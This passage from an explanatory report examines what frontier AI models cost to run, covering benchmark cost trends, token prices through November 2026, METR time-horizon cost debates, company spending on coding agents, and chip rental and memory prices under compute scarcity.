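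Some of the progress came without higher spending. On GPQA-Diamond, the best-value models improved by 1.30 a year on the logit scale, but by only 0.68 once the group held the cost of running the test constant, so about half of the improvement accompanied higher spending. The same adjustment made less difference on AIME, where the rate fell from 2.6 to 2.2, and on SWE-bench Verified, where it fell from 1.1 to 0.89. The group suggests that mathematics and programming gained more from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful answers. This improves the model without directly making it more expensive to run.

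The range of 3 to 18 is based on only seven record-holding models for GPQA-Diamond and five for each of the other tests. With so few models, a single unusually expensive one can change the trend a great deal, and the fits can't reliably separate the effect of price from that of time. For the AIME record-holders, the fit even associates a higher price with a lower score.

The starting price matters as much as its growth rate. The median price of running GPQA-Diamond on a best-value model was 8 cents, so an 18-fold increase would bring it to only $1.44. By contrast, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran o3 at high effort on the ARC-AGI puzzles in late 2024.

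Gundlach and colleagues warn that if frontier costs keep rising, access may concentrate among people and organisations with large budgets. That group would include big companies as well as states.

### List prices up to December 2026

The study ends in November 2025. Developers' published prices extend the record, but they are per token rather than per result. TestingCatalog, a site that follows AI releases, recorded OpenAI's prices for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, for less than half the price of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. The November prices come from Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI's price list *Flagship models*. A "cache read" is the reuse of text the model has already processed.

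| Date | Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cache reads, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | $14 | – |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | $21 | $168 | – |
| Before June 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | over $20 | over $100 | – |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $50 | $1.00 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 | $0.25 |
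| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $1.00 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $0.20 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $0.40 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.10 |

The price of tokens from leading models has gone both up and down since 2023. Epoch AI puts GPT-4's price at $37.50 per million tokens, counting three input tokens for every output token. On the same weighting, GPT-4o cost $7.50 in May 2024 and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81 at the end of 2025. Mythos Preview then cost more than $40, and Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra each cost $16. Tokens from the best models of late 2026 therefore cost a little less than half as much as GPT-4's did in 2023, although the newer models are far more capable.

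Individual product lines have become cheaper. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that Anthropic sold Claude Opus 4.5 at a third of its predecessor's price. OpenAI charges $2 and $10 for GPT-6 Sol, half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies then added more expensive lines, with Fable above Opus and Astra above Sol, so someone who always bought the top model would have seen prices rise.

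Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, described the November cut as part of a price war because it made Fable 5.2 20% cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. By 21 November, OpenAI listed GPT-6.2 Astra at the same $8 and $40. Anthropic and OpenAI had also both charged $10 and $50 in September. Separately designed models are unlikely to cost the same to run, so the matching prices are weak evidence of serving cost and suggest that each company was watching the other.

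One model can also have several prices, depending on how long the customer will wait. OpenAI takes 40% off GPT-6.2 Astra's price for eligible work that it can take up to eight hours to finish, which brings output to $24 per million tokens. Its fastest service costs three times the standard rate. This will rise to six times the standard rate, or $240 per million output tokens, in March 2027. Anthropic charges double for a mode that makes Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times faster.

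### What a finished task costs

Customers pay per token, with a separate price for each kind, such as input or output. The output price that developers advertise can determine only a small part of an agent's bill, because the model receives the session so far as input each time the agent takes a step. When Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5.2 on its Intelligence Index, a collection of tests in knowledge work, science and programming, the model processed 28.3 billion input tokens and generated 275 million output tokens, or about a hundred to one.

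At $40 per million tokens, the output cost $11,000. The input would have cost $226,400 at the full $8, but only $5,660 if all of it had qualified as cache reads at 20 cents. Some of it was new text, so the actual input cost was between these two figures.

The price of cache reads has fallen much faster than the advertised prices. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut it by 75% in September but left Fable's base prices unchanged. After another cut in November, cache reads cost a fifth of what they had in June, while input and output prices had fallen by only 20%. Assuming for simplicity that all the input was cache reads, the tokens Fable 5.2 used in these tests would have cost about $42,000 at Fable 5's prices, compared with $16,700 at its own.

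Yet tasks cost more, because the newer models used more tokens. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that an average task cost $3.14 with Fable 5 and $3.76 with Fable 5.1, both at their highest effort setting. Fable 5.1 wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens and scored four points higher, at 66. Without the cheaper cache reads, its average task would have cost about $5.16.

Much of that extra cost improved the score very little. At the next lower effort setting, Fable 5.1 scored 65 and cost $2.72 per task, so gaining the last point raised the cost per task by 38%.

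OpenAI's prices, by contrast, rose. GPT-6 Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the average task cost only about 60% more, and a coding task cost about 15% more, at $7.09. Astra needed a third as many tokens as Sol on the coding tasks. These measurements support OpenAI's claim that it trained Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries.

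Competition can also quickly lower the price of a record result. Two days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1, OpenAI released Astra, which tied with it on the index but cost $3.26 per task instead of $7.63. In July, Anthropic had undercut its own model. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) describes Claude Opus 5 as effectively tied with Fable 5, at a 26% lower cost per task.

These comparisons include two costs for Fable 5.1, $3.76 and $7.63 per task, measured eight days apart with no change in Anthropic's prices. Artificial Analysis had revised its index in between, and the model's score fell from 66 to 53. Cost per task is therefore comparable only within one version of the index. As models improve, testers replace easy tasks with harder ones that take more tokens, so part of any long-run rise in cost per task comes from harder tasks.

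That makes the latest increase hard to measure exactly, but it looks large. On a still newer version of the index, GPT-6 Astra scored 57 at $6.24 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. Fable 5.2 scored 65 at $26.54 per task. If both results come from the same version, as their dates suggest, the record score rose by eight points and the cost per task more than quadrupled.

Costs also rose within the Fable line, despite lower token prices. Artificial Analysis gives a cost of $10.85 for Fable 5.1 at its second-highest effort setting. Fable 5.2 cost 2.4 times as much at its highest setting, though the different settings account for some of the increase.

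Buyers who accept a somewhat weaker model pay far less. The Decoder reported that a set of business tasks cost $3.48 each with Fable 5 and 3 cents each with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 12 points lower.

The software around a model also affects the cost of using it. The programmer Simon Willison noted that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, at a cost of $26,000 with the test's standard software. With OpenAI's own software, which let the model reuse earlier reasoning, it scored 99.9% for $19,000.

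Gundlach and colleagues found too wide a range of growth rates to tell when frontier costs might exceed ordinary business budgets. A task that starts at $26.54 would reach $1 million in less than four years if its cost rose 18-fold every year, and in almost ten years if it tripled every year. Both projections assume that someone keeps buying as the price rises. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) compare models on specialist work in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, and argue that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks.

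## Is the best AI worth its cost to private buyers?

A higher price deters buyers only if it exceeds the value of the work. A company that pays three times as much per task as it did last year still gains if each task now replaces ten times as much paid labour. For work people can already do, wages put a rough ceiling on P, the most a private buyer would pay, because the buyer could hire someone instead. The cost ratio is the inference cost of a task divided by a skilled person's pay for the same task, so a ratio below 1 means the model is cheaper. Some buyers will accept a ratio above 1 for work they need sooner than people could finish it.

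### Ord's case that hourly costs are rising

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, rates models by their "time horizon". A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds at half of the software tasks that take skilled people two hours. The horizons of the best models have grown exponentially for years. In December 2025, Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether the cost of reaching those horizons was growing exponentially too.

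Ord had reason to expect this from his earlier paper, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. It compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had trained to reason at length, with an earlier Sonnet that he took to be its starting point. The newer model scored 34 percentage points higher on hard mathematics problems. The training added 6 points when replies stayed the same length, and the other 28 came from replies up to 30 times as long, which cost up to 30 times as much. Longer replies also accounted for 63% of the gain on GPQA-Diamond and 92% on AIME.

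To compare models with people, Ord defined hourly cost as the cost of a task at the model's time horizon divided by the hours a person would need for it. If the length of the tasks models can do and the cost of doing them both triple every year, the hourly cost stays the same and models keep whatever advantage they have over people. If cost grows faster than length, the best models increasingly show what is possible rather than what is practical.

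Ord couldn't just use METR's costs, because METR wants to know the best each model can do and often lets models run long after extra spending has stopped helping. Ord instead used a chart METR had published with its results for OpenAI's GPT-5. It plots the time horizon T that each model reaches against the budget B for each task. The line for human engineers is nearly straight, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The models' curves rise steeply and then flatten.

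Ord marked two points on each curve. At the "sweet spot", B/T is at its lowest. Below that budget, spending 10% more extends the horizon by more than 10%, while above it the gain is less than 10%. At the "saturation point", spending 10% more extends the horizon by only 1%. Ord called that threshold somewhat arbitrary, but it falls roughly where the curves visibly level off.

| | Cost per human-equivalent hour, cheaper point | Cost per human-equivalent hour, at or near full range |
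|---|---|---|
| Human engineer | $120 | $120 |
| OpenAI o3 | $40 (sweet spot) | $350 (1.5-hour tasks) |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (2-hour tasks) |
| xAI Grok 4 | $0.40 (sweet spot) | $13 (start of plateau) |

At $350 an hour, o3 would cost $525 for a task that an engineer would finish for $180, and it would fail half the time. Models on the chart with longer time horizons also tended to cost more per hour, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. He concluded that practical use of AI agents would fall further and further behind METR's trend.

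Ord warned against relying on the finding that OpenAI's newer models cost as much as people. METR's page suggested that the costs for these models were still estimates based on o1, an older model. Ord was puzzled that they looked so much more expensive than Anthropic's and xAI's models, and thought the true costs might be several times lower. If o3's true cost were a third of the estimate, it would be $117 an hour, just below the engineer's rate.

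The chart also covered few models, and some of their curves jump at the end because the models didn't answer until they had to. Ord had not yet plotted hourly cost against release date, which is needed to support a claim about growth over time.

### What successful runs cost

METR also publishes token counts for individual runs, so each task can be priced separately. A 2026 reply to Ord multiplied each run's tokens by the model's list price and divided the result by the human cost of the same task. For current frontier models, the median ratio was roughly 3% on tasks that the model completed and that were about as long as its time horizon. At that ratio, a task that takes a $120-an-hour engineer one hour would cost about $3.60 to run on the model. The ratio showed no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

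The reply's main objection is that Ord divided the budget needed for very long tasks by a shorter time horizon. Suppose a model completes every task it can do at $2 per human-equivalent hour, so a one-hour task costs $2 and a four-hour task costs $8. METR calculates a time horizon by fitting a curve to results on tasks of many lengths, so a few successes on four-hour tasks might raise the horizon from 1 hour to 1.6 hours. Those successes require a budget of at least $8 per task. Ord's method divides $8 by 1.6 hours and gives $5 an hour, even though no task cost more than $2 an hour.

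The real gap is larger, because the budget has to cover the most expensive of the successes that raise the time horizon. GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, but it needed a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a time horizon in that range. The method overstated typical hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. Because the error varies so much between models, it could also create a false trend or hide a real one.

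This criticism seems right about what customers pay for successes, since they don't pay for the unused part of a budget. It also separates two causes of rising bills. The model may be doing a week's work instead of an hour's, or it may be using more computing for each hour of human work it replaces. Only the second cause brings the cost closer to the value of the work.

The reply also calculated how much a strict spending limit would slow progress. It considered a company that stops any run once its cost reaches a set fraction of human pay. The company's chance of getting a result is the chance that the model can do the task, multiplied by the chance that a successful run stays under the limit. The model's affordable time horizon is the length of the longest task for which the company's chance is at least 50%.

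These horizons doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, both with no spending limit and with limits from a quarter down to a thirty-second of human pay. The strictest limit allows $30 for an eight-hour task that would cost $960 in wages. Some models failed to meet it, but enough recent ones did to continue the trend.

### The tasks that models fail

One weakness of the 3% figure is that models may succeed mainly on the cheap tasks of any given length. There is some evidence of this in the data, where the cost ratio among successful runs fell as tasks got longer, probably because models could finish only the long tasks that were unusually easy for them.

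Two checks reduce the concern. First, models complete most tasks at the 80% time horizon, so the successes there are a less selective sample. Cost ratios at that horizon were still well below 1, although o1 and o1-preview were notably more expensive. Second, including failed runs raised the median ratio for o1, o1-preview and o3, but hardly changed it for most other models.

Neither check measures what it would have cost to complete the tasks that the models failed. Some might have needed ten times as many tokens, and others might have been impossible at any price. A government couldn't buy the impossible results either, so cost isn't what keeps private buyers from getting them. A government's budget could give it an advantage only on tasks that a model fails at ordinary cost but completes at very high cost.

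For ordinary work, failures raise the cost modestly. METR (2026) describes a measure called cost-of-pass in a review of ways to compare agents with people. It is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. If a buyer can keep trying, and each attempt costs 3% of human pay and has a 50% chance of success, the cost-of-pass is 6% of human pay.

Someone also has to find out which attempts failed. Let c be the inference cost of an attempt and k the cost of checking it, both as fractions of human pay for the task, and let p be the chance of success. The expected cost of a good result is then

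(c + k) / p.

If c is 3%, p is 50%, and checking takes a tenth as long as the task, the total cost is 26% of human pay. If checking takes half as long, the total is 106%, and the buyer would do better to hire someone for the whole job. Nearly all of that 106% is the reviewer's pay, which a government would also have to cover, so inference at this price would be a small part of the reason for not using the model.

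METR's software tasks have clear goals and easily scored results, so k is low. In much office work, people discover what the task is as they do it, and checking the results takes longer.

### Where extra spending stops helping

People and models also respond differently to larger budgets. In July, METR (2026) proposed measuring the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human expert would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the expert on budgets below that point and less on budgets above it.

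METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then spent more than $10,000 running agents on a version of the program that people had already improved 78 times. It estimated expenditure horizons from zero to about $3,000.

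The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human labour would have produced a gain of about 4%.

A sensible buyer would therefore stop paying for the agent well before $10,000 and spend the rest of the money on people. Cheaper tokens would have made little difference, because 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs went on experiments, for which the agents had continuous use of four machines with H100 chips. METR thinks that better-designed runs would be considerably cheaper but would probably not increase the maximum gain.

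The estimate of human effort is very uncertain, and METR measured agents working alone, whereas most researchers work with agents. The Decoder notes that the tests left out the newest models of the time, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. METR expects the expenditure horizon to disappear once agents beat people at every budget. Anyone with enough valuable work would then have reason to spend far more on inference.

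Returns can also diminish without reaching a limit. Suppose a model's cost ratio is 3% on tasks of a certain length, and each doubling beyond that length takes eight times as much inference. Human pay only doubles, so the cost ratio quadruples each time, from 3% to 12%, 48% and 192%. The model would become more expensive than people on tasks about six times as long. Buyers who valued speed could still use it for such work, but ordinary companies would leave the work to their staff.

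### How long a high price lasts

The price of a new ability may not stay high, even where Ord is right about what it is at first. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (Epoch AI, February 2026) argues this in reply to his work on reasoning models. His cost analysis covers only models that were among the best available at their release, so it leaves out how much cheaper the same ability later became.

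Epoch estimated very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of five to ten a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell by a factor of only about three in eight months, equivalent to about five in a year.

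If a new ability costs k times what a buyer would pay and its cost falls by a factor of f each year, the buyer has to wait log k / log f years. Even on Ord's uncorrected figures, o3 cost only 2.9 times as much as an engineer, a gap that would close in six to eight months at Epoch's rates. A hundredfold gap would take two years at the faster rate and almost three at the slower one. In Epoch's example, the first AI able to rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 to use for the job. On the most optimistic assumption, the price falls to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

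Epoch agrees with Ord that costs can be high at first, and it has doubts about its own trend. Models may need a minimum size to be good general agents, which would limit how cheap they can become. Distilled models also tend to be more brittle and to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Waiting doesn't help a buyer who always needs the best current model, for instance to stay ahead of a rival that has it.

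### What companies pay

On tasks of moderate length, even the most expensive models of late 2026 cost far less than an engineer. Claude Fable 5.2 cost an average of $26.54 per task in Artificial Analysis's tests, about what an engineer paid $120 an hour earns in 13 minutes. If half its attempts failed, each success would still cost less on average than half an hour of the engineer's pay, not counting the cost of checking the work.

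Longer tasks can justify much larger inference bills. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company now has a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. At $120 an hour, three eight-hour days of a researcher's work cost $2,880. That would buy 72 million output tokens from Fable 5.2, about a quarter of what the model generated in all of Artificial Analysis's tests.

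A better model can also be worth paying for if it saves its user time. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. At $150 an hour, the 3.6 hours saved are worth $540, so an employer could pay up to that much extra for Fable 5 on this job. This estimate comes from one task in a pilot study, so it may not apply to other work.

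The heaviest known users work for the companies that make the models. At the beginning of 2026, the typical OpenAI researcher rarely used coding agents (The News International, *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding*, 2026). The median researcher's use then reached $162 a day in July and more than $600 by mid-August, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*一天烧7000美元！OpenAI研究员疯狂用AI写代码*, 2026). The top tenth used more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day. By November, top researchers' use had reached as much as $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

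An engineer at $120 an hour costs $960 for an eight-hour day. The median researcher in August was using tokens that cost about two thirds as much as an engineer, and $23,000 would pay for 24 engineers for a day. OpenAI's agents were far from replacing that many people. Udinmwen reports that they completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference.

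These sums overstate what OpenAI spends, because they value tokens at the prices outside customers pay. If OpenAI's gross margin is 50%, as Epoch AI guesses, $7,000 worth of tokens costs about $3,500 to serve. But if customers are waiting for the same chips, OpenAI also gives up the revenue from serving them.

In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson estimated the recent growth rate from the same kind of figures. That rate can't last long, because twelve more doublings would take the median researcher's usage from $600 to almost $2.5 million a day. OpenAI says its researchers are writing code faster and running more experiments, but cautions that overall research progress probably won't keep pace with those measures.

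Other companies have been less sure that heavy use is worth the money. 凤凰网 reports that earlier in the year some of them encouraged employees to use as much AI as possible and even published rankings of the heaviest users. The practice became known as "tokenmaxxing". By the summer, the rising cost of the best models was causing concern, and a growing number of companies found that the productivity gains might not justify the bill. Ranking employees by tokens encourages waste, so cutting back afterwards doesn't mean that the useful work had become too expensive.

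Consumer products are under more obvious financial strain. *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'* (Forlini, 2026) reported in November that Elon Musk said SpaceX's personal assistant cost too much to sustain relative to its revenue. Musk suggested that the company was reducing the assistant's computing, so users reached their limits sooner.

OpenAI offers its assistants, called Dots, only to subscribers who pay $100 a month. Each Dot has its own computer in the cloud. Artificial Analysis measured a cost of $6.24 for an average task with GPT-6 Astra, so $100 would cover 16 tasks a month. An assistant that reads email and books tickets all day does far more than that, although most of its tasks are smaller. OpenAI responded by sending some of the work to GPT-6.1 Terra, a smaller model. Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, expects costs to fall rapidly.

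In these cases, private users turn away from the best model because of its cost. But these users would pay very little for each task, and the same model is still sold to companies that would pay more.

### When one project costs millions

Wages aren't a useful ceiling for work that nobody could do at any wage. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry connected with Paul Erdős's unit-distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. METR notes that OpenAI also published the model's chance of success at different amounts of inference. For such research, P depends on what the result is worth and how likely the model is to find it.

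Suppose an attempt costs $2 million and has a 10% chance of success. The expected cost of a result is $20 million, and a buyer should go ahead only if the result is worth more than that. The buyer must also be able to survive a run of failures. If the attempts are independent, there is a 35% chance that the first ten all fail, and the buyer would then have spent $20 million without getting a result. A drug company with many projects can absorb such a loss, but a small laboratory can't, even if the result would be worth more than its expected cost.

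More attempts also bring smaller and smaller gains. According to a summary quoted by METR, the success rate of AlphaCode, an earlier system for programming contests, rose from close to zero on the first try to over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. At a hypothetical price of one cent per try, the first 15 points would cost $10 and the next 15 would cost $9,990. The extra tries would be worth paying for only if a solution were worth more than about $66,600. Most programming problems are worth less than that, but many companies have problems worth far more.

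Private buyers are most likely to stay if they can apply a result on a very large scale. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, so a method that cut that spending by 1% would save it almost $99 million a quarter. It could rationally pay tens of millions of dollars for the inference needed to find such a method. A chip designer or a large cloud company could make a similar calculation. Few public bodies could save as much from a small improvement in their operating costs.

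A company can also pay a great deal for a result it can keep to itself, such as a patentable drug. METR observes that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%, so a buyer for whom mistakes are very expensive may pay for several times the usual inference to remove the last errors.

Pure mathematics is harder to finance privately. Once someone publishes a proof, anybody can use it, so the buyer can't collect most of its value. A university department might offer $50,000 for a theorem whose eventual benefit to the public is far greater. A government that counted the whole benefit could bid more than any ordinary company, as governments do for other basic research. The condition P < C ≤ G could then hold.

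AI developers are an exception, and the geometry result is an example. Solving a famous problem tests and advertises their models, and they pay only the serving cost, with no profit margin. Rich donors may also pay for mathematics that will never earn them anything. Mathematicians without such a patron can often wait for the cost to fall. If Epoch's rate held, a proof that cost $10 million to find would cost $1 million to $2 million a year later and $100,000 to $400,000 the year after that.

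A government is most likely to be the only buyer when the work is urgent and has little commercial value. An intelligence agency in a crisis, for example, can't wait two years for the price to fall, and the answer it needs may be of no use to private customers. A trading firm with a few hours to act on a forecast can't wait either, but it can pay for the answer out of the profit it expects to make.

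## If computing power runs short, who gets it?

Even a trading firm or ministry willing to pay enough for an answer needs chips to produce it. When demand for computing exceeds supply, chip rents rise until some buyers drop out. Higher rents raise C, the cost of serving a task. A shortage would leave the best models to governments only if governments outbid every private user for nearly all the chips that run those models.

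### Demand and capacity

Demand for running AI models appears to be growing faster than the world's capacity to run them, according to a May 2026 comparison by Epoch AI. The combined arithmetic speed of all installed AI chips grows 3.4-fold a year, and their memory speed grows 4.1-fold. The slower rate sets the limit in the long run, so capacity for a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year. Demand appears to grow about tenfold a year, based on the number of tokens Google processes. The research newsletter Exponential View estimates similar growth for all providers combined.

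If both rates held, the ratio of demand to capacity would rise by a factor of 2.9 every year. The date when demand would overtake capacity depends on the starting levels. For capacity, the table below uses Epoch AI's two figures for Kimi K2.6 on Nvidia's newest chips, one for short prompts and one for very long ones.

To estimate demand, the institute assumed that the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily all used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, including around a million output tokens per employee per day. Apple reportedly allows some engineers $300 of tokens a day, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi. Total demand would then be between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The table shows how long demand would take to overtake capacity if both trends continued from these levels.

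| Capacity at the start | Demand of 200 million a second | Demand of 4 billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion a second (8,000-token prompts) | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 500 million a second (128,000-token prompts) | 10 months | already eight times too high |

Coding agents work with long texts, so they belong nearer the bottom row. But the capacity figures cover only about 40% of the world's AI computing power, because they leave out older Nvidia chips and all chips from other makers. If the missing chips ran Kimi equally well, the eightfold shortfall would shrink to about threefold.

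The growth rates are also uncertain, because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind these tokens are, and prices changed a lot over the period. The tenfold figure counts tokens that providers processed, so they must have had the machines to do it. If capacity for a fixed model grew only 3.4-fold, the rest of the growth had to come from idle chips, smaller models or better software. Epoch AI thinks smaller and more efficient models made much of it possible. The token counts therefore don't measure how much more people would have bought from the largest models if more chips had been available.

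### Quotas and waiting lists

Some customers got less than they wanted. In late March, heavy users of Claude reached a five-hour usage limit in 20 minutes. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, Anthropic told subscribers that their sessions would use up the limit faster at peak hours. It also stopped some outside tools from using flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator, while the number of developers using Codex, its coding assistant, rose to four million a week.

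Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI computing who co-founded Epoch AI, told the magazine that subscriptions come under pressure first because a customer who uses a model ten times as heavily costs the provider about ten times as much but still pays $20 a month. He thought the companies preferred usage limits to higher prices because limits let everyone keep some access, but he expected prices to balance supply and demand eventually. He also pointed out that a $20 subscriber often uses more than $20 worth of computing. The limits therefore partly withdrew a discount, and they affected companies that pay by the token much less.

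Nvidia also rations its chips. *直击英伟达财报电话会，Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (王 and 谭, 2026) reports on the company's 17 November call with analysts, where Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia charges its customers the same prices and schedules deliveries according to whether a site is funded and ready for the equipment. If a customer has a weak credit rating, Nvidia may also ask whether anyone has promised to buy the computing. Under those rules, a government can't get chips sooner by offering more for each one, but having a finished building with a power supply would help.

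Chip makers respond slowly to a shortage. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and customers were still asking for more. Heim said a new factory can bankrupt TSMC if it doesn't run at 80% of capacity, so the company is wary of building for demand that may not materialize.

### Chip rents

Rents for AI chips rose through most of 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the increase by May at about 30%, with Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely causes. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* cites figures from the data firm Silicon Data showing that renting Nvidia's B200 at short notice cost 28% more in November than in May. One-year contracts had risen by 22% and two-year contracts by 14%. Kress said that some customers had renewed leases on Hopper chips, the generation that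 includes the H100, at up to twice the original price.

By 28 November, a B200 cost $9.52 an hour to rent and the newer B300 cost $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The worked example for Kimi assumed $5 an hour for chips of this generation. At $9.52, a million output tokens on a fully loaded rack cost 48 cents instead of 25. Older chips remain much cheaper. In mid-October, customers paid $2.74 an hour for an H100, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

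Doubling the rent on computing power matters little for the tasks that models do well. If inference costs 3% of what a person would charge, doubling that cost raises it to 6%. Higher rents end the uses that were barely worth running.

The state of the market became less clear at the end of November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. In *AI*, a newsletter issue of 30 November, Parekh (2026) wrote that Anthropic was returning chips and that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. Parekh also expected new American limits on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres to leave more chips for American developers. A few days later, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who described AI start-ups quietly trying to pass on capacity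 they had overcommitted to.

Some rents also rose in the same weeks. The B300's fell by 5.7% in the week to 28 November, but those of the B200, H100 and H200 all increased. A few weeks of mixed prices can't establish that the shortage is over, but they do suggest that rents were high in 2026 partly because buyers reserved more than they needed.

How much a buyer pays also depends on how long it commits. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) collects contract prices per megawatt of data centre capacity, mostly from builders' disclosures.

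| Length of commitment | Yearly price per megawatt |
|---|---|
| Three to six months | about $40 million |
| 90 days' notice after an initial period | $22 million to $50 million (HSBC estimate) |
| Three years | over $20 million |
| Five years | $9.7 million to $18.7 million |

A customer who rents computing power for five years therefore pays between a quarter and a half of the short-term price. States have good credit, which should help them get long contracts. But many legislatures approve spending one year at a time, and a government that needs a great deal of computing power in a crisis would have to pay the short-term prices at the top of the table.

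### Memory

AI chips depend on fast memory, and its price has risen much more than chip rents. DRAM is the working memory in computers and phones, and AI chips use a stacked version called HBM. According to figures from the research firm TrendForce, reported in Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), DRAM contract prices rose about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third, and are forecast to rise 20% in the fourth. Together these increases would triple the price in nine months.

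By December, TrendForce expected fourth-quarter prices to rise 10% to 15% for ordinary DRAM and 15% to 20% with HBM included. Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026) attributes part of the slowdown to long-term agreements that cap the price of nearly half of all purchases. Phone and PC makers were also reaching the limit of what they could pay. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) also reports that AI servers are keeping prices rising while consumer electronics makers struggle to absorb the cost.

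TrendForce forecasts that DRAM prices will rise more and more slowly in 2027, by a total of 8% to 31% over the year, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). TrendForce expects output to keep growing, but industry sources cited in Han's *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (2026) expect the leading manufacturers to supply 30% to 50% less for two or three quarters.

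Expensive memory makes investment totals misleading. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) projects that the big cloud companies' capital spending will rise by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, and that memory's share of it will rise from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027. For every $100 they spent in 2025, they would spend $198 in 2026 and $297 in 2027. The amount left for everything except memory, including buildings and processors, would fall from $105 in 2026 to $95 in 2027.

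### Last year's model or this year's

Leicht thinks cheaper models, the usual answer to worries about scarcity, won't solve the problem for buyers who need the best model. Efficiency gains may make the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos very cheap within a year, but by then those buyers will need its successor, which he expects to cost more than Mythos did. Last year's model would do little to protect a bank from attackers using this year's. He therefore expects scarce frontier tokens to go to the best-placed buyers.

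Prices since then only partly support his argument. Mythos 5 was cheaper per token than Mythos Preview, but the cost of completing a task with the best models has risen. His argument also applies only where buyers compete on the quality of their AI. An insurer, for example, can sort claims with an older model without losing anything to a rival.

Epoch AI expects much the same division of the chips but is less worried about it. If demand outgrows capacity, the price of tokens from large models will rise, and people will use those models for work that justifies the price, such as coding. Everyday users will move to smaller models. Because small models improve quickly, those users may still be able to do everything they can do with AI today, even as their models fall further behind the best ones.

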